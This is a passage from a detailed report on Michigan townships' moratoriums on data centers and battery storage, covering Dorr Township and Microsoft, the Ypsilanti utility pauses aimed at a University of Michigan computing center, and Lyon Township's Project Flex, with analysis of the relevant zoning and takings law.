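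A moratorium does little to prevent this. A town that refuses applications for a year will miss the deadline, and a town that is still writing its rules has no compatible ordinance to offer. Portage's pause can stop a battery that falls below either threshold. A 20 MW facility would be too small for the state route, and so would a 100 MW facility that runs for only one hour, because it discharges 100 MWh. The pause can also stop data centers of any size, since the act doesn't cover them. A company planning a data center with a very large battery next to it might be able to seek state approval for the battery, but it would still need the city's approval for the data center.

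Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told FOX 17 that municipalities were "extremely limited" in how they could regulate these energy projects. WKZO reported that 70 townships had sued over the commission's claim that it, not local communities, decides where battery facilities go. If the townships win, a local pause could stop more projects than it does now.

The trustees of Oshtemo Township argued about this before they paused battery storage in November 2025. Trustee Kristin Cole thought lithium-ion batteries were too new and wanted to send developers a message. "If they want to go to state, let them go to state," she said, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Michigan Township enacts one-year battery storage moratorium*. The moratorium passed its first reading 5 to 2, and the final vote was unanimous. Cole's position makes sense if the aim is to register an objection,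 but a township that wants some say over a large battery on its farmland is better off adopting rules the state will recognize, even though those rules cannot be very strict.

Oshtemo has instead moved to lengthen its pause. Like Portage, it uses both zoning and non-zoning measures, with one of each for energy systems and for data centers, or four ordinances in all, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township plans to align energy and data center moratoriums* (2026). Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Moves to Extend Data Center and Energy Storage Moratoriums* (2026) reports that the board approved first readings of extensions through 2027 on November 24, with final votes set for December 8. The planning commission recommended the extensions on December 3 after a public hearing, according to *Oshtemo Township Planning Commission Recommends Extending Energy and Data Center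 Moratoriums* (2026). If the board adopts them, Oshtemo will have kept battery applications out for more than two years, though the state route will have been open to developers of the largest projects throughout.

### What counts as a data center

Almost every office has a room with servers in it, so a definition has to distinguish a data center from a building that merely contains computers. Dame's memo in Portage describes a data center as "a place housing computer systems and associated parts". That is fine as a planner's summary, but as a legal definition it would cover a hospital's server room. Marengo Township's narrower definition covers a facility "used primarily for the storage, management, processing, and transmission of digital data". The word "primarily" excludes the hospital, but a developer could dispute whether the definition applies when, for instance, a factory and a large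 computing hall share one building.

Other towns listed the uses they meant to cover. Texas Township, west of Portage, adopted a 12-month pause that took effect on July 5. Delaney reported that its definition covers facilities that house equipment for storing digital data and explicitly includes artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency mining. Kalamazoo's August resolution names four uses: a "data center, battery energy storage systems, cryptocurrency mining center, and AI data center", according to Watershed Voice's *Kalamazoo city commission passes one year data center moratorium* (2026). An AI data center is already a data center, but naming it separately stops a developer from claiming that its project is something newer that the resolution missed. Lyon Township widened its pause to cover other kinds of large buildings.

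Kalamazoo's city commission gave final approval to its pause on October 5. City Attorney Aaron Leal said the permanent rules could not simply copy another community's language because Kalamazoo has few large undeveloped sites, according to *Kalamazoo city commission enacts one-year moratorium for data centers* (McNeill, 2026). A definition written for a campus on hundreds of acres of farmland may likewise miss a data center in an old factory, which is the more likely project in a built-up city.

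A pause's scope also depends on which official act it forbids. Kalamazoo's resolution stops the "acceptance and/or processing" of applications, so a developer cannot file one. Comstock's ordinance stops the township from considering them. Ypsilanti's March ordinance stopped only the issuing of permits. The Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, which governs its own land in the Upper Peninsula, went furthest. In April its board prohibited developing, approving or operating AI data centers on tribal land until a future board lifts the ban, according to *Michigan Moratoria* (2026), a dataset of local pauses.

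Exemptions further narrow a pause. In Hayes Township, in northern Michigan, people feared that someone would redevelop the former Big Rock Point nuclear plant as a data center. The board removed an exemption from the draft moratorium after a debate about loopholes. Removing exemptions makes it harder to evade a pause, but it also makes the pause harder to defend in court. The Michigan Court of Appeals upheld Orion Township's pause in 2009 partly because applicants could ask for a waiver.

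### Water and sewer in the Ypsilanti area

The largest proposal in Ypsilanti Township is a $1.2 billion computing center that the University of Michigan plans to build with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The township could not settle what happens to the project by defining a data center in its zoning code. A Los Alamos official told The Michigan Daily in January that the site would be used for nuclear weapons research.

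The university is exempt from local zoning because of its standing in state government. Michigan's constitution gives an elected Board of Regents general supervision of the university and control of its spending, so a township that refused to let it build would be overruling another branch of the state. For other state bodies, Michigan courts ask whether the legislature meant to exempt them, and in 1999 the state's Supreme Court held that the Department of Natural Resources had to obey a township's zoning when it built a boat launch. The university has a stronger claim than the department because the constitution sets out the university's powers.

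The university still needs a water supply. On April 15, 2026, the township board unanimously asked the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, which provides water and sewer service to the township, the city and several other communities, to stop making commitments to data centers. A week later the authority agreed to a 12-month pause. Two of its commissioners, Brenda Stumbo and Gloria Peterson, also sit on the township board.

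The pause covers hyperscale and mid-sized data centers, AI computing facilities and high-performance computing centers. The last category matters because the university calls its project a "high-performance computing facility", not a data center. The authority will not connect such projects, reserve capacity for them or promise to expand its pipes, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It also will not issue "will-serve letters", which state that a utility will supply a project. Developers often need these letters before lenders or permitting agencies will proceed. During the year, the authority plans to study water supply, sewage capacity, costs, customers' rates, environmental effects and emergency planning.

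Stumbo, the township's supervisor, warned that "two large data centers could take our capacity just like that", which could block new homes and businesses, according to a Planet Detroit story that Michigan Public republished. The published figures don't support that warning for the two proposed projects. The university's center could use up to 500,000 gallons of water a day, and a $1 billion data center that Thor Equities proposed in nearby Augusta Township could use 1 million. The authority's director estimated the spare capacity of its wastewater plant at 4 to 5 million gallons a day. Even if all that water became sewage, the two would take 30% to 38% of the spare capacity. But the state's analysis put a large data center's use as high as 5 million gallons a day, so one center that size could take all of it. The authority's last wastewater master plan dates from 2018, which is a better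 argument for a study than Stumbo's warning.

A water pause can also delay projects that a zoning pause would not affect. Augusta Township's board had already approved the rezoning for Thor's data center over strong opposition from residents, but the authority's pause could still hold up the project. One of those residents, Wendy Albers, told the authority that the pause would give communities time for due diligence. A developer would have trouble challenging the pause under section 207, the rule against total bans, because that rule applies to zoning ordinances and zoning decisions, and the authority does not zone land. The developer would more likely have to argue that a public utility cannot refuse a customer it has the capacity to serve, and the authority's own estimate of spare capacity would support that argument.

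### Power lines and the university

In August 2025 the township's board asked the university to move its planned data center from a site near the Huron River to one near West Willow, a neighborhood with well above average exposure to pollution on the state's environmental justice index. On March 31, 2026, the board went further and opposed putting the center anywhere in the township, calling it a high-value target for terrorists and foreign adversaries. When the authority debated the water pause, Leah Mills-Chapman, a West Willow resident, supported it on grounds of racial and environmental justice.

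The university went ahead and announced in August 2026 that it had finalized its site on Textile Road. A week later the township board considered a second kind of utility pause, this time on electricity, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Ypsilanti Township eyes moratorium on power transmission to slow U-M data center*. The utility DTE is to build a substation for the project with enough power for 80,000 homes. By the usual local comparison that is about 100 MW, which puts the center at the lower edge of hyperscale. The project may also need new transmission towers and wider line corridors.

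On August 18 the Ypsilanti Township board paused "major electric utility infrastructure" for six months. Braddock (2026), in *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures*, tied the vote to the university's project. 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* called it a delaying tactic, which is fair, since the board had openly said it wanted the project gone.

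The electric pause is legally weaker than the water pause. DTE is a private company, so the university's exemption does not obviously cover it, and the township may be able to regulate DTE's part of the project. But DTE could argue that the substation exists to serve an exempt university. State law also lets the Public Service Commission approve major transmission lines despite conflicting local rules. And under the reasoning in the Ellington Township case, the board would have had to follow the state's zoning procedure.

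The university did not respond to questions about the water pause in April. In an online statement cited in Michigan Public's April story, it promised 200 jobs and said the center would help with public work on national security, energy, medicine and the climate. It answered the township's opposition in August by confirming the site. The electric pause was due to run until mid-February 2027 and the water pause until April 22 of that year, so under their terms both still applied in December 2026.

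## The length of a pause in Dorr Township

Most of Michigan's data center moratoriums last between six months and a year. Ypsilanti Township's lasts six months for power lines and twelve for water. In February 2026, the board of Dorr Township, a community of more than 7,500 people south of Grand Rapids, publicly debated the same two lengths. Its attorney advised six months, some residents wanted far longer than a year, and the board voted 4 to 2 for twelve months. A longer pause gives planners more time to write rules but is harder to defend in court if the landowner, which in Dorr was Microsoft, sues.

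### A warehouse on industrial land

Microsoft bought 272 acres of prime farmland in the township in 2024 for about $48 million, or roughly $176,000 an acre. The company was vague about its plans, and Wilcox reports that many people expected solar panels. In December 2025 Microsoft and Lakeshore Advantage, a regional economic development group, announced that they had been working with local leaders on a data center that would take up 128 of the acres.

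The township's zoning favored Microsoft. Jason Derry, who works for the township's code inspection contractor, told the planning commission that a data center would count as a warehouse. The ordinance permits warehouses by right on industrial land such as Microsoft's. The commission would review a site plan, but the state did not require a public hearing on it, according to Town Broadcast's *Dorr residents express concerns about Microsoft plans*.

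Whoever wrote the warehouse category was presumably not thinking of data centers. Microsoft representative Meredith Lizza wrote to Supervisor Jeff Miling that data centers, unlike distribution warehouses, don't have trucks coming and going around the clock. Residents were more worried about water. Chris Potter said that everyone nearby relied on private wells, and that if the wells "get contaminated or dry, that's on us" (FOX 17's *Potential Microsoft data center sparks concerns among Dorr Township residents*). Neighbors also feared noise and light at night. Warehouse rules are unlikely to cover groundwater or the hum of cooling equipment, so the township had a good reason to write new ones.

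Few people had expected the project. Trustee Pat Champion said in December that the planning commission had held public hearings on the master plan, which allowed for this kind of project, and that hardly anyone had come. At the same meeting, Miling acknowledged that he had met with Microsoft three times, which irked the audience (Town Broadcast's *Dorr Twp. Board gets an earful about Microsoft project*). In January he told residents that the township's attorney had advised the board not to discuss the project because the board knew nothing about it, as Schultz reported in *Dorr Twp. Board pelted again by data center criticisms*. The advice was cautious, but that explanation cannot have sounded convincing from a supervisor who had met with the company.

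### The vote

The board voted on February 26. Dorr Township's official meeting calendar, *Township Board*, confirms the date, since the next regular meeting was on March 19.

More than 75 people came, and Town Broadcast recorded what many of them wanted. Rhonda Winters asked for a pause until someone proved that the data center would do no harm, and suggested 18 months. Dean Morgan said that six months wasn't enough and that the board had known about the project since 2023. Nick Barlow opposed a moratorium because he wanted the township to refuse the data center outright, which the board could not lawfully promise to do.

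Russ Vogt objected that data centers turn water into steam, which creates visual hazards. That describes evaporative cooling, but Microsoft said days later that its planned data center in nearby Gaines Township would recirculate its water. Michelle Holcomb said that her property tax assessment had risen by $3,000 and that someone had blamed the expected data center. Even if that was the cause, the effect on her tax bill should be small, because Michigan limits the yearly growth of a property's taxable value to 5% or inflation, whichever is lower, until the property changes owners. Fritz Haney made a more practical request for a way to make Microsoft pay for any problems and keep its noise controls working, which an ordinance can partly provide.

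Miling told the meeting that the attorney, Cliff Bloom, had suggested six months. Trustee John Tuinstra agreed, because he thought the property owner and the state would be less likely to intervene in a shorter pause. Treasurer Sheila Reitz wanted to give the planning commission more time to work on an ordinance amendment. Clerk Debbie Sewers and trustees Champion and Dan Weber joined her in voting for twelve months, while Miling and Tuinstra preferred six. Weber also sat on the planning commission, so he had a fair idea of how long the work would take. The board has seven seats, but Dorr Township's *Resident Welcome Packet* (2026) lists one as vacant, which probably explains the six votes.

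Jonah Miller, who represented Microsoft, then told the crowd that the company supported the township taking its time. "We will pay our own way," he promised. Microsoft could wait, because it had not filed a site plan and the state will keep certifying new projects for its data center tax exemption until the end of 2029.

Local reports differ on whether the pause covers all data centers or only Microsoft's. Town Broadcast's story opens by describing a moratorium on data centers "by Microsoft", but its headline refers to data centers in general. Lanthorn, Grand Valley State University's student newspaper, also referred to data centers in general when it reported in June that the pause had put Microsoft's project on hold. Neither report quotes the measure. A general pause is much more likely, since the stated purpose was to amend an ordinance that applies to everyone. It would also be safer,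 because naming one company would invite the claim that the township had singled it out. The difference has been small in practice, as Microsoft is the only company known to want a data center in Dorr.

### How long is reasonable

No Michigan statute sets a maximum length for a local moratorium. The length only has to be reasonable for the work involved, so twelve months could be fine in a township that is rewriting its zoning but too long in one that is doing nothing. Boards often write findings into their moratoriums with this test in mind, but the findings help only if the board then does the work. Dundee Township's *Resolution To Extend Data Center Moratorium to 180 days* (2025), for example, includes findings that the board was acting in good faith, that it expected "diligence and swift action", and that no owner would lose the reasonable use of their property for an unreasonable time.

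Christopher Patterson, a municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public in June 2026 that courts generally accept moratoriums of six months to a year, which he called a "pretty tight timeline" for writing a real set of rules. A community has to check its master plan, choose the districts where data centers could go and set standards for them. Many communities also commission studies of water, electric capacity and noise. If Patterson is right about the law and the workload, a careful township will use nearly all the time a court is likely to allow.

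The leading federal case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2002. Development around Lake Tahoe was sending more nutrients into the water, which fed algae and made the lake less clear. The regional planning agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land for 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984, while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that this was a *taking*, for which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay. They said the court should treat the moratorium like a permanent ban for as long as it lasted, because they could build nothing during that time.

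The court rejected that argument by 6 votes to 3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a temporary ban does not destroy the value of land, because the value recovers when the ban ends. He said judges should instead weigh the facts of each case, including how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. He also worried that if every pause required compensation, planners would rush their decisions or give up on planning. But he wrote that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", and he did not declare 32 months acceptable in every case.

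Fruitland Township's moratorium includes a finding that Michigan courts recognize moratoriums as a legitimate way to "preserve the status quo" while a community works out a development strategy. The wording closely follows Stevens's opinion, so the township seems to have attributed the U.S. Supreme Court's language to Michigan courts.

Dorr's twelve-month pause is just short of the length at which Stevens became skeptical. Microsoft would have a weak claim for compensation in any case. It could argue that it paid $48 million for land where the zoning already allowed a data center. But it could still have the land farmed during the pause, and it is hard to put a dollar value on a year's delay to a project with no site plan.

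A more realistic lawsuit would ask a judge to void the pause and make the township accept a site plan. *Tahoe-Sierra* would be little help to the township in such a case, because it was about compensation. Ellington Township's wind moratorium failed because of its legal form and because the board skipped zoning procedure, so shortening it to six months would not have saved it. Dorr's pause may have the same weakness. The planning commission knew at its February meeting that a moratorium might come from the board the following week, but Town Broadcast's *Dorr Plan Commssion works on 'other ordinances'* describes no hearing on it. Hopkins Township's *Zoning Ordinance Amendment Temporary Moratorium Authority and Temporary Moratorium For Data Centers* (2026), a draft from the same county, follows Garfield Township's safer approach of first writing the power to adopt moratoriums into the zoning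 ordinance.

### What fits into six months

Dorr's meeting calendar supports Reitz's position. A six-month pause from February 26 would have ended on August 26, a day before the board's August meeting. To adopt new rules in time at a regular meeting, the board would have had to vote on July 23. The planning commission would have had to hold its public hearing by July 21, and because the hearing required at least 15 days' notice, a draft would have had to be ready at the commission's June meeting. That left four monthly meetings, March through June, to write the rules. Special meetings could have sped this up, but the commissioners were local residents with other commitments. In February they were finishing an ordinance on concrete curbs that had already taken several months.

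Other townships have found six months too short. Dundee Township's board considered another extension in May 2026, according to its minutes. Marion Township, near Howell, was planning in July to extend its pause through February 2027. Its planning commissioners were still discussing whether to write separate rules for small, large and hyperscale data centers or one set for all (Marion Township's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026)). Almira Township's *Ordinance #26-01 of 2026* (2026) imposed a six-month pause, though the board expected writing the rules to take up to twelve.

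These examples can also support Bloom's advice. A board that starts with six months has to decide in public whether to continue, and if a developer sues, it can point to the work done so far. With twelve months, a board can let half a year pass before anyone asks for a draft. Townships also have less to write from scratch now that the Michigan Townships Association has produced a sample data center ordinance for its members, described in *MTA sample data center ordinance now available*. The sample can supply definitions and noise standards, but each township still has to decide where a data center could go.

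Cascade Township, east of Grand Rapids, reached a sensible compromise with a six-month pause that its board can extend by another six. It also set up a temporary subcommittee to draft the rules with staff and lawyers before they go to the planning commission, according to Hoodline's *Cascade Township slams brakes on Microsoft data center push near Grand Rapids* (2026). The pause can last twelve months, like Dorr's, but the board has to justify the second half. The board of Manchester Township, in Washtenaw County, adopted a much longer moratorium of two years in October 2025, according to *Public notice*, posted by Swanson (2025). A township could need two years if it were also redoing its master plan, but it would have to show a judge steady progress.

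### Microsoft's other sites

Lanthorn's June list of places where Microsoft had proposed data centers includes only Dorr, Gaines and Lowell townships. Cascade isn't on it, despite the Hoodline headline.

In Gaines Township, just over the county line from Dorr, Microsoft needed a rezoning, so the township had far more say over the project than Dorr did. The planning commission tried to hold a hearing in December 2025, but more than 250 people came, exceeding the fire code's limit. Bloom, who is also Gaines's attorney, announced the problem (WOOD Radio's *Gaines Township hearing on Microsoft rezoning for data center postponed* (2025)). The township rescheduled the hearing for February 12 in a high school auditorium. Microsoft then asked for another delay, saying it was still working out the project's size and design and wanted to use residents' comments, according to WOOD Radio (2026).

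It held an open house on March 3 instead. The company showed a design with a setback of 200 to 300 feet and planted earth banks to reduce noise. It wanted to start building in a year and expected to open in about three. Its spokespeople could not say how much water or electricity the data center would use, as Schultz reported in *Microsoft tries to explain data centers in Gaines Twp*. They and staff from the utility Consumers Energy said the project would not raise household rates, citing new state-approved tariffs meant to make large users cover the cost of serving them. Residents could not check that promise without a figure for the project's electricity demand.

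Lowell Township's board rejected a six-month pause by a vote of 5 to 2 on May 18, although many residents had spoken in favor of it. Some in the audience booed and called for recalls. Microsoft was considering a $1 billion hyperscale campus in a business park in the township. Trustee Andy Vander Ziel, who voted no, said that he was not an expert and that the township should bring in people who were. Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026) reports that the board later formed a committee to draft an ordinance. Lowell therefore began the same work as Dorr, but Microsoft could proceed in the meantime. The company said it was still refining its application.

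A pause is most useful where the zoning already allows the project. Gaines Township could reject a rezoning without a pause, though it would risk a lawsuit like the one Saline Township faced. Dorr had no rezoning to reject, so if Microsoft had filed a complete plan for its "warehouse" in March, the township would have had little choice but to approve it.

### Dorr's year

The planning commission's main work on energy in early 2026 was an ordinance on battery storage, not data centers. Derry told the audience that the two were unrelated and that the township needed battery rules if it wanted any say under Public Act 233. The commissioners thought the draft allowed batteries too close to neighboring houses, so they tripled the minimum distance to 300 feet. They hoped to finish the ordinance in March.

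Dan Beute, the commission's chairman and a member since 2015, resigned from all his township posts that spring after a health scare that he attributed to stress. At the meeting where a colleague read his letter aloud, residents accused the township's code contractor of also working for Microsoft. An employee replied that the firm served only local governments, Schultz reported. By early December, no news report had described a draft data center ordinance for Dorr.

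Microsoft, meanwhile, has waited to present a plan. At the Gaines open house, a spokesperson said the company wanted to see Dorr's rules first and would present a plan that complied with them once the moratorium ended. In mid-November the industry database Baxtel, in its entry *Microsoft*, still classed the Dorr property as a "land bank", meaning land held for future development. The entry gives 2030 as the planned year for the 128-acre site and 2033 for the remaining 144 acres, which have no announced project. If those dates are right, the pause has probably not delayed Microsoft.

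Baxtel describes an agreement with Consumers Energy for up to 1,000 MW, enough for about 800,000 homes. Microsoft may be able to spread that power across Gaines, Lowell and Dorr. Baxtel gives no separate figure for Dorr.

Dorr's pause expires around February 26, 2027. If the township has no data center rules by then, Microsoft can file its plan under the warehouse category, as it could have before the pause. The board could extend the pause, but it would then last more than a year, and the township would have little progress to show a judge. The planning commission's last scheduled meeting of 2026 was on December 15.

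## A project approved before the pause in Lyon Township

When Dorr Township voted for its pause, Microsoft owned land there but had not filed a plan. In Lyon Township, about 30 miles west of Detroit, the planning commission conditionally approved a data center campus called Project Flex on September 8, 2025, almost six months before the township board adopted a moratorium on March 2, 2026. Anger about Project Flex led to the moratorium, but it covered only new applications.

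### Approved in a month

Project Flex would put six buildings, with about 1.8 million square feet of floor space, and an electrical substation on 172 acres in New Hudson, a community in the township. The developer is Verrus, a California company. Planet Detroit reports that the holding company Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners operates it, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the investors. Walbridge, the general contractor, has owned the land since the mid-1980s. *Fact check* (Newman, 2026) reports that Walbridge is also leading construction of the Saline Township data center and is a partner in one that Google plans near Detroit's airport.

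Verrus applied on August 7 and received conditional approval 32 days later, according to WXYZ's *Lyon Township residents blindsided by AI data center approval near homes*. The commission could act that quickly because Lyon Township, unlike Saline Township, had industrial land. The site has been zoned industrial since the 1950s, and the ordinance listed data processing and computer centers as permitted uses, so Verrus didn't need a rezoning, a public hearing or a vote by the elected board.

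Many neighbors learned of the project only around December, even though the township seems to have followed the rules. Mike Kazy found out through his seat on the township's Downtown Development Authority and told the people on his street himself. Kimberly Killian, whose neighborhood begins 300 feet from the industrial zone, said she was heartbroken. Trustee Lise Blades later pointed out that the September agenda had openly called Project Flex a data center (Mathews, 2026, *Oakland County Election Commission Approves Recall Petition Language For Lyon Township Board*). Kazy had said months earlier that showing up to every meeting was "not realistic for everybody".

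Verrus has not publicly confirmed who would use the computers. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is a plausible but unconfirmed candidate. Mathews names it, though in a passage that appears to come from a campaign group's press release, and a news story reposted on Populer also describes it as the intended user. Verrus and Anthropic both signed a Michigan pledge to pay the grid costs of their projects, according to TechInformed's *Michigan secures big tech pledge on data center grid costs*, but so did Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

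### Residents' concerns and the developer's answers

About 125 people came to a planning commission meeting in January 2026 to object to Project Flex, although it was not on the agenda. On January 22 the township held an information session in a high school auditorium, with Verrus, Walbridge and the utility DTE on the panel. Hundreds attended, and protesters chanted outside in the cold (Carmody, 2026, *Lyon Township residents skeptical about data center project in their community*). Officials took questions submitted beforehand but no public comment. Sheriff's deputies removed one woman, and ClickOnDetroit's *Oakland County residents speak out over massive data center* (2026) reports that officials cut the session short after the crowd began shouting.

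Nancy Hopkins, who lives about a mile from the site, worried that the cooling system and generator fuel could pollute her well. Others feared that the data center would drain the aquifer. Verrus told the January meeting that the project would not affect household wells, because its closed-loop cooling system would reuse the same water. It later committed to using less than 12 million gallons a year, or about 33,000 gallons a day. The company describes this as 99% less than a traditional data center uses. That is about right if a traditional data center uses 3 million gallons a day, the middle of the range in the state's 2024 analysis.

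In August, Jeff Bladen, Verrus's head of energy and policy, said that the project would use most of its water for landscaping and a cooling mist on hot summer days. He also offered to include a water-use limit in an agreement with the township (Rajkovic, 2026, *Project Flex Developer to Go Back Before Lyon Township Planners in September*). Residents had good reason to want the limit in writing, since another part of the design had already changed.

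The plans for backup power changed after the August 2025 site plan application, which proposed batteries for outages of less than four hours and diesel generators for longer ones. *Presentation On Lyon Township Data Center Held Thursday Night* (Mathews, 2026) reports that Verrus said at the January session that it had no permits for diesel generators and no plans to install them. Residents who complained about diesel fumes had reason to, because the plan on file included the generators. By July the company was promising batteries and a limited number of natural gas generators for safety systems, according to WXYZ's *Project Flex data center eyes final Lyon Township approval amid pushback* (2026). The change addresses the risk of diesel fuel leaking into wells, but gas generators still produce some exhaust.

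The first noise study, by the consulting firm Kimley-Horn, predicted 44 dB(A) (decibels weighted to match human hearing), which was below the township's daytime and nighttime limits. But it did not measure the diesel generators, which can reach 110 dB(A) according to a trade publication cited by Planet Detroit. The township found the study lacking and moved to hire its own sound expert. Verrus later promised no more than 50 dB(A) at the property line, a stricter limit than the 55 decibels in Saline Township's settlement.

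*Lyon Twp Residents Sound Off on Proposed Data Center* (Rajkovic, 2026) reports that a man at an early January board meeting said Project Flex would need five times the power of all the township's households. The 2020 census counted about 23,000 residents, which suggests roughly 8,000 households. At the locally used ratio of 80,000 homes per 100 MW, five times their demand is about 50 MW. His estimate was probably too low, because the Saline Township data center has only about a fifth more floor space than Project Flex, and Newman puts its demand at 1,400 MW.

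DTE said that the grid could handle the load and that Verrus would pay the whole cost of connecting to it. Vladimir Dvorkin, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told WXYZ that other customers could be almost unaffected if the operator installed enough batteries on the site. Neither answer fully addresses Hopkins's worry about her bills, which also depend on what DTE spends on power plants and how regulators divide that cost.

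Verrus says the project would bring 210 permanent jobs, up to 2,000 construction jobs and more than $300 million in tax revenue over 17 years. In a statement to CBS News Detroit for *Residents push back against proposed data center in Lyon Township, Michigan*, the company said the township would receive up to $40 million of that revenue, or about $2.4 million a year, and that up to $265 million would go to state and local education.

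### The March vote

Trustees listened to nearly three hours of public comment on March 2 before adopting the moratorium. The vote was unanimous, according to Hoodline's *Lyon Township Slams Brakes On Mega Data Centers After Resident Backlash* (2026), which retells a Detroit News report. Blades wanted to act that night instead of waiting for the next meeting. One resident asked why the board had chosen 180 days when some nearby communities had chosen a year.

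The proposal before the trustees dealt with data centers, but Trustee Robert Swain warned that if the board left out other large land uses, it would end up "right back in the position where we are now." The board then widened the moratorium to cover any development of 100,000 square feet or more. Developers cannot avoid it by calling a huge building something other than a data center, but it also stops large warehouses and factories that nobody had complained about. It is unclear from Hoodline's account whether the moratorium still covers smaller data centers.

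The township attorney described the vote as both a halt and a direction to the planning commission. The township's planner, civil engineer and outside consultants were to review the ordinances, especially the rules on land, water and energy use, noise and backup power. Supervisor John Dolan wanted rules with "teeth". One trustee called the list of studies "a heavy lift" and the six-month deadline optimistic. The trustee doubted that anyone on the board would object to an extension.

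The board set September 8 as the end date, 190 days after the vote rather than 180, probably because the trustees usually meet on Mondays and September 7 was Labor Day. Michigan Public later said, probably by mistake, that the township enacted a 180-day moratorium in May. The length matches the March measure, and local reports on the board's work that May discuss a drainage easement, not a second moratorium.

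Hoodline refers to a motion that the trustees amended and passed in one evening. If the board did nothing more formal, the moratorium had the same weakness as Ellington Township's wind resolution, which a federal judge voided. A developer with a new project could have tried to exploit that weakness. Verrus had less reason to, because Project Flex already had preliminary approval and the moratorium was unlikely to affect it, as Rajkovic noted the next day.

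### When a project is safe from new rules

In Michigan, an approved project is protected from later zoning changes only if the developer has started to build. This protection is called a *vested right*. In *City of Lansing v. Dawley* (1929), the Michigan Supreme Court held that ordering plans, surveying land and removing old buildings were preliminary steps that did not create a vested right. In *Heath Township v. Sall* (1993), a case about a planned mobile home park, the same court looked for a tangible change to the land because an owner's intentions were not enough. In *Schubiner v. West Bloomfield Township* (1984), the Michigan Court of Appeals required a valid building permit and substantial construction.

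The rule prevents owners from cheaply locking in old zoning by filing a plan whenever they hear that a town is about to change it, though it seems harsh to a developer who has spent millions on engineers.

| Stage | Michigan example | Protection from a new zoning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Land bought | Microsoft in Dorr Township | No vested right |
| Application filed | Raeden in Gibraltar | No vested right, though a court may ask whether the town acted in bad faith |
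| Site plan conditionally approved | Project Flex in Lyon Township | No vested right, but the developer can hold the township to its approval |
| Final site plan approved | Google in Van Buren Township | The same, with no conditions left for planners to dispute |
| Building permit issued | None identified | Still not enough without substantial construction |
| Construction well under way | Related Digital in Saline Township | Vested right |

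Verrus was still far from construction in March. It had not satisfied all the conditions of its approval, which included a sound study. After that, it still needed a detailed engineering review and permits from the county drain office, the state environmental agency and others before it could break ground. Under the leading cases, it had no vested right, so a new zoning ordinance adopted that month could in principle have applied to Project Flex. The moratorium did not cover the project because the board limited it to new applications.

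The board had good reasons not to go further. Michigan's zoning act makes an approved site plan part of the official record and requires later decisions about the project to be consistent with it, unless the owner agrees to a change. The act also requires planners to approve a plan that complies, so if Verrus met the September conditions, the commission would have had few grounds to refuse the final plan under the existing ordinance.

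Changing the ordinance would have been risky too. Under *Landon Holdings v. Grattan Township* (2003), a Michigan judge normally applies the zoning in force when the case is decided, but can disregard an amendment that a town adopted in bad faith to give itself a defense in court. If the township adopted a rule after months of protest against one project and then applied it to that project, it would invite an accusation of bad faith. The township could answer that it was also preparing for other data centers, and the studies it ordered in March would help prove it.

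Blades told Mathews that the board had no legal authority to overturn the commission's approval, and that trying would probably cost residents millions of dollars and still leave them with a data center. The ordinance supports her on the board's authority, because it gave the decision to the commission. The cost is harder to predict. A new ordinance aimed at an unbuilt project would be easier to defend than a reversal of its approval, but few townships would want to pay to test one in court.

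Opponents could also have argued that the moratorium barred what WXYZ called Verrus's fourth application for the site, which the company submitted in July while the moratorium was in force. The moratorium stopped new applications of 100,000 square feet or more, and Project Flex is 18 times that size. The township treated the submission as a revision of the plan it had conditionally approved in September. That seems right if the buildings and their use stayed the same, but a large enough redesign would have strengthened the opponents' argument.

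### The easement, the recall and the lawyer's letter

The moratorium did not help opponents, so they focused on the project's unmet conditions and the trustees. Their group, No Data Center Lyon Township, included more than 2,000 residents. In late April, a county election commission approved the wording of petitions to recall all seven trustees. The group had supported the wording but said it would not collect signatures itself.

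The petitions cited, rather than the data center, a pay raise that the trustees had approved for themselves in January. Michigan requires the stated reason for a recall to be factual, and the trustees had never voted on Project Flex, which may explain the choice. Trustee Kristofer Enlow called the raise a cost-of-living increase that went to all township employees. Craig Kreutzberg, the group's spokesperson, openly said that the real aim was to get the board to find grounds for withdrawing the approval, and that it "would be a win" if the threat of a recall was enough. New trustees could not have withdrawn the approval themselves, but they would have had a say in who sat on the planning commission.

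In May the board considered a request from Walbridge and Oakland County's water resources office for an easement over 50 feet of township land, for a drain bypass to manage stormwater. The board unanimously refused, although the trustees had approved every other easement for developments in Walbridge's business park, according to the story reposted on Populer. A political group had sent residents mailers in favor of this one.

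Refusing was cleverer than trying to reverse the site plan approval, because the board was acting as a landowner. A township's duty to approve a compliant site plan does not oblige it to let a developer use public land. Verrus could still argue that the board had denied a routine request only to block a lawful project. The story overstated the effect of the refusal when it reported that Project Flex had effectively been stopped. In July, Verrus returned with a plan that gave more detail on the location of a drainage pond and included a promise to pay for improvements to the New Hudson Drain.

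The company's lawyer, Benjamin Bayram, wrote to the township on May 27, arguing that Project Flex was permitted by right and met every requirement, according to WXYZ's *Lyon Township residents push back on data center as developer threatens lawsuit*. He also argued that the township kept raising issues that had no place in a site plan review. He expected the planning commission to act by June 8, and said Verrus would seek court orders and damages under state and federal law if there was further delay.

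Residents filled the hall on June 8 and spilled outside. Melissa Noble told the meeting that "good neighbors don't blackmail their neighbors". State Senator Jim Runestad, who had proposed a statewide moratorium, also spoke against the project. The commission did not vote. Township officials said they had never planned a vote for that night and had several more weeks to review the plan (Rajkovic, 2026, *Lyon Twp Residents Steadfast in Opposition to Data Center*).

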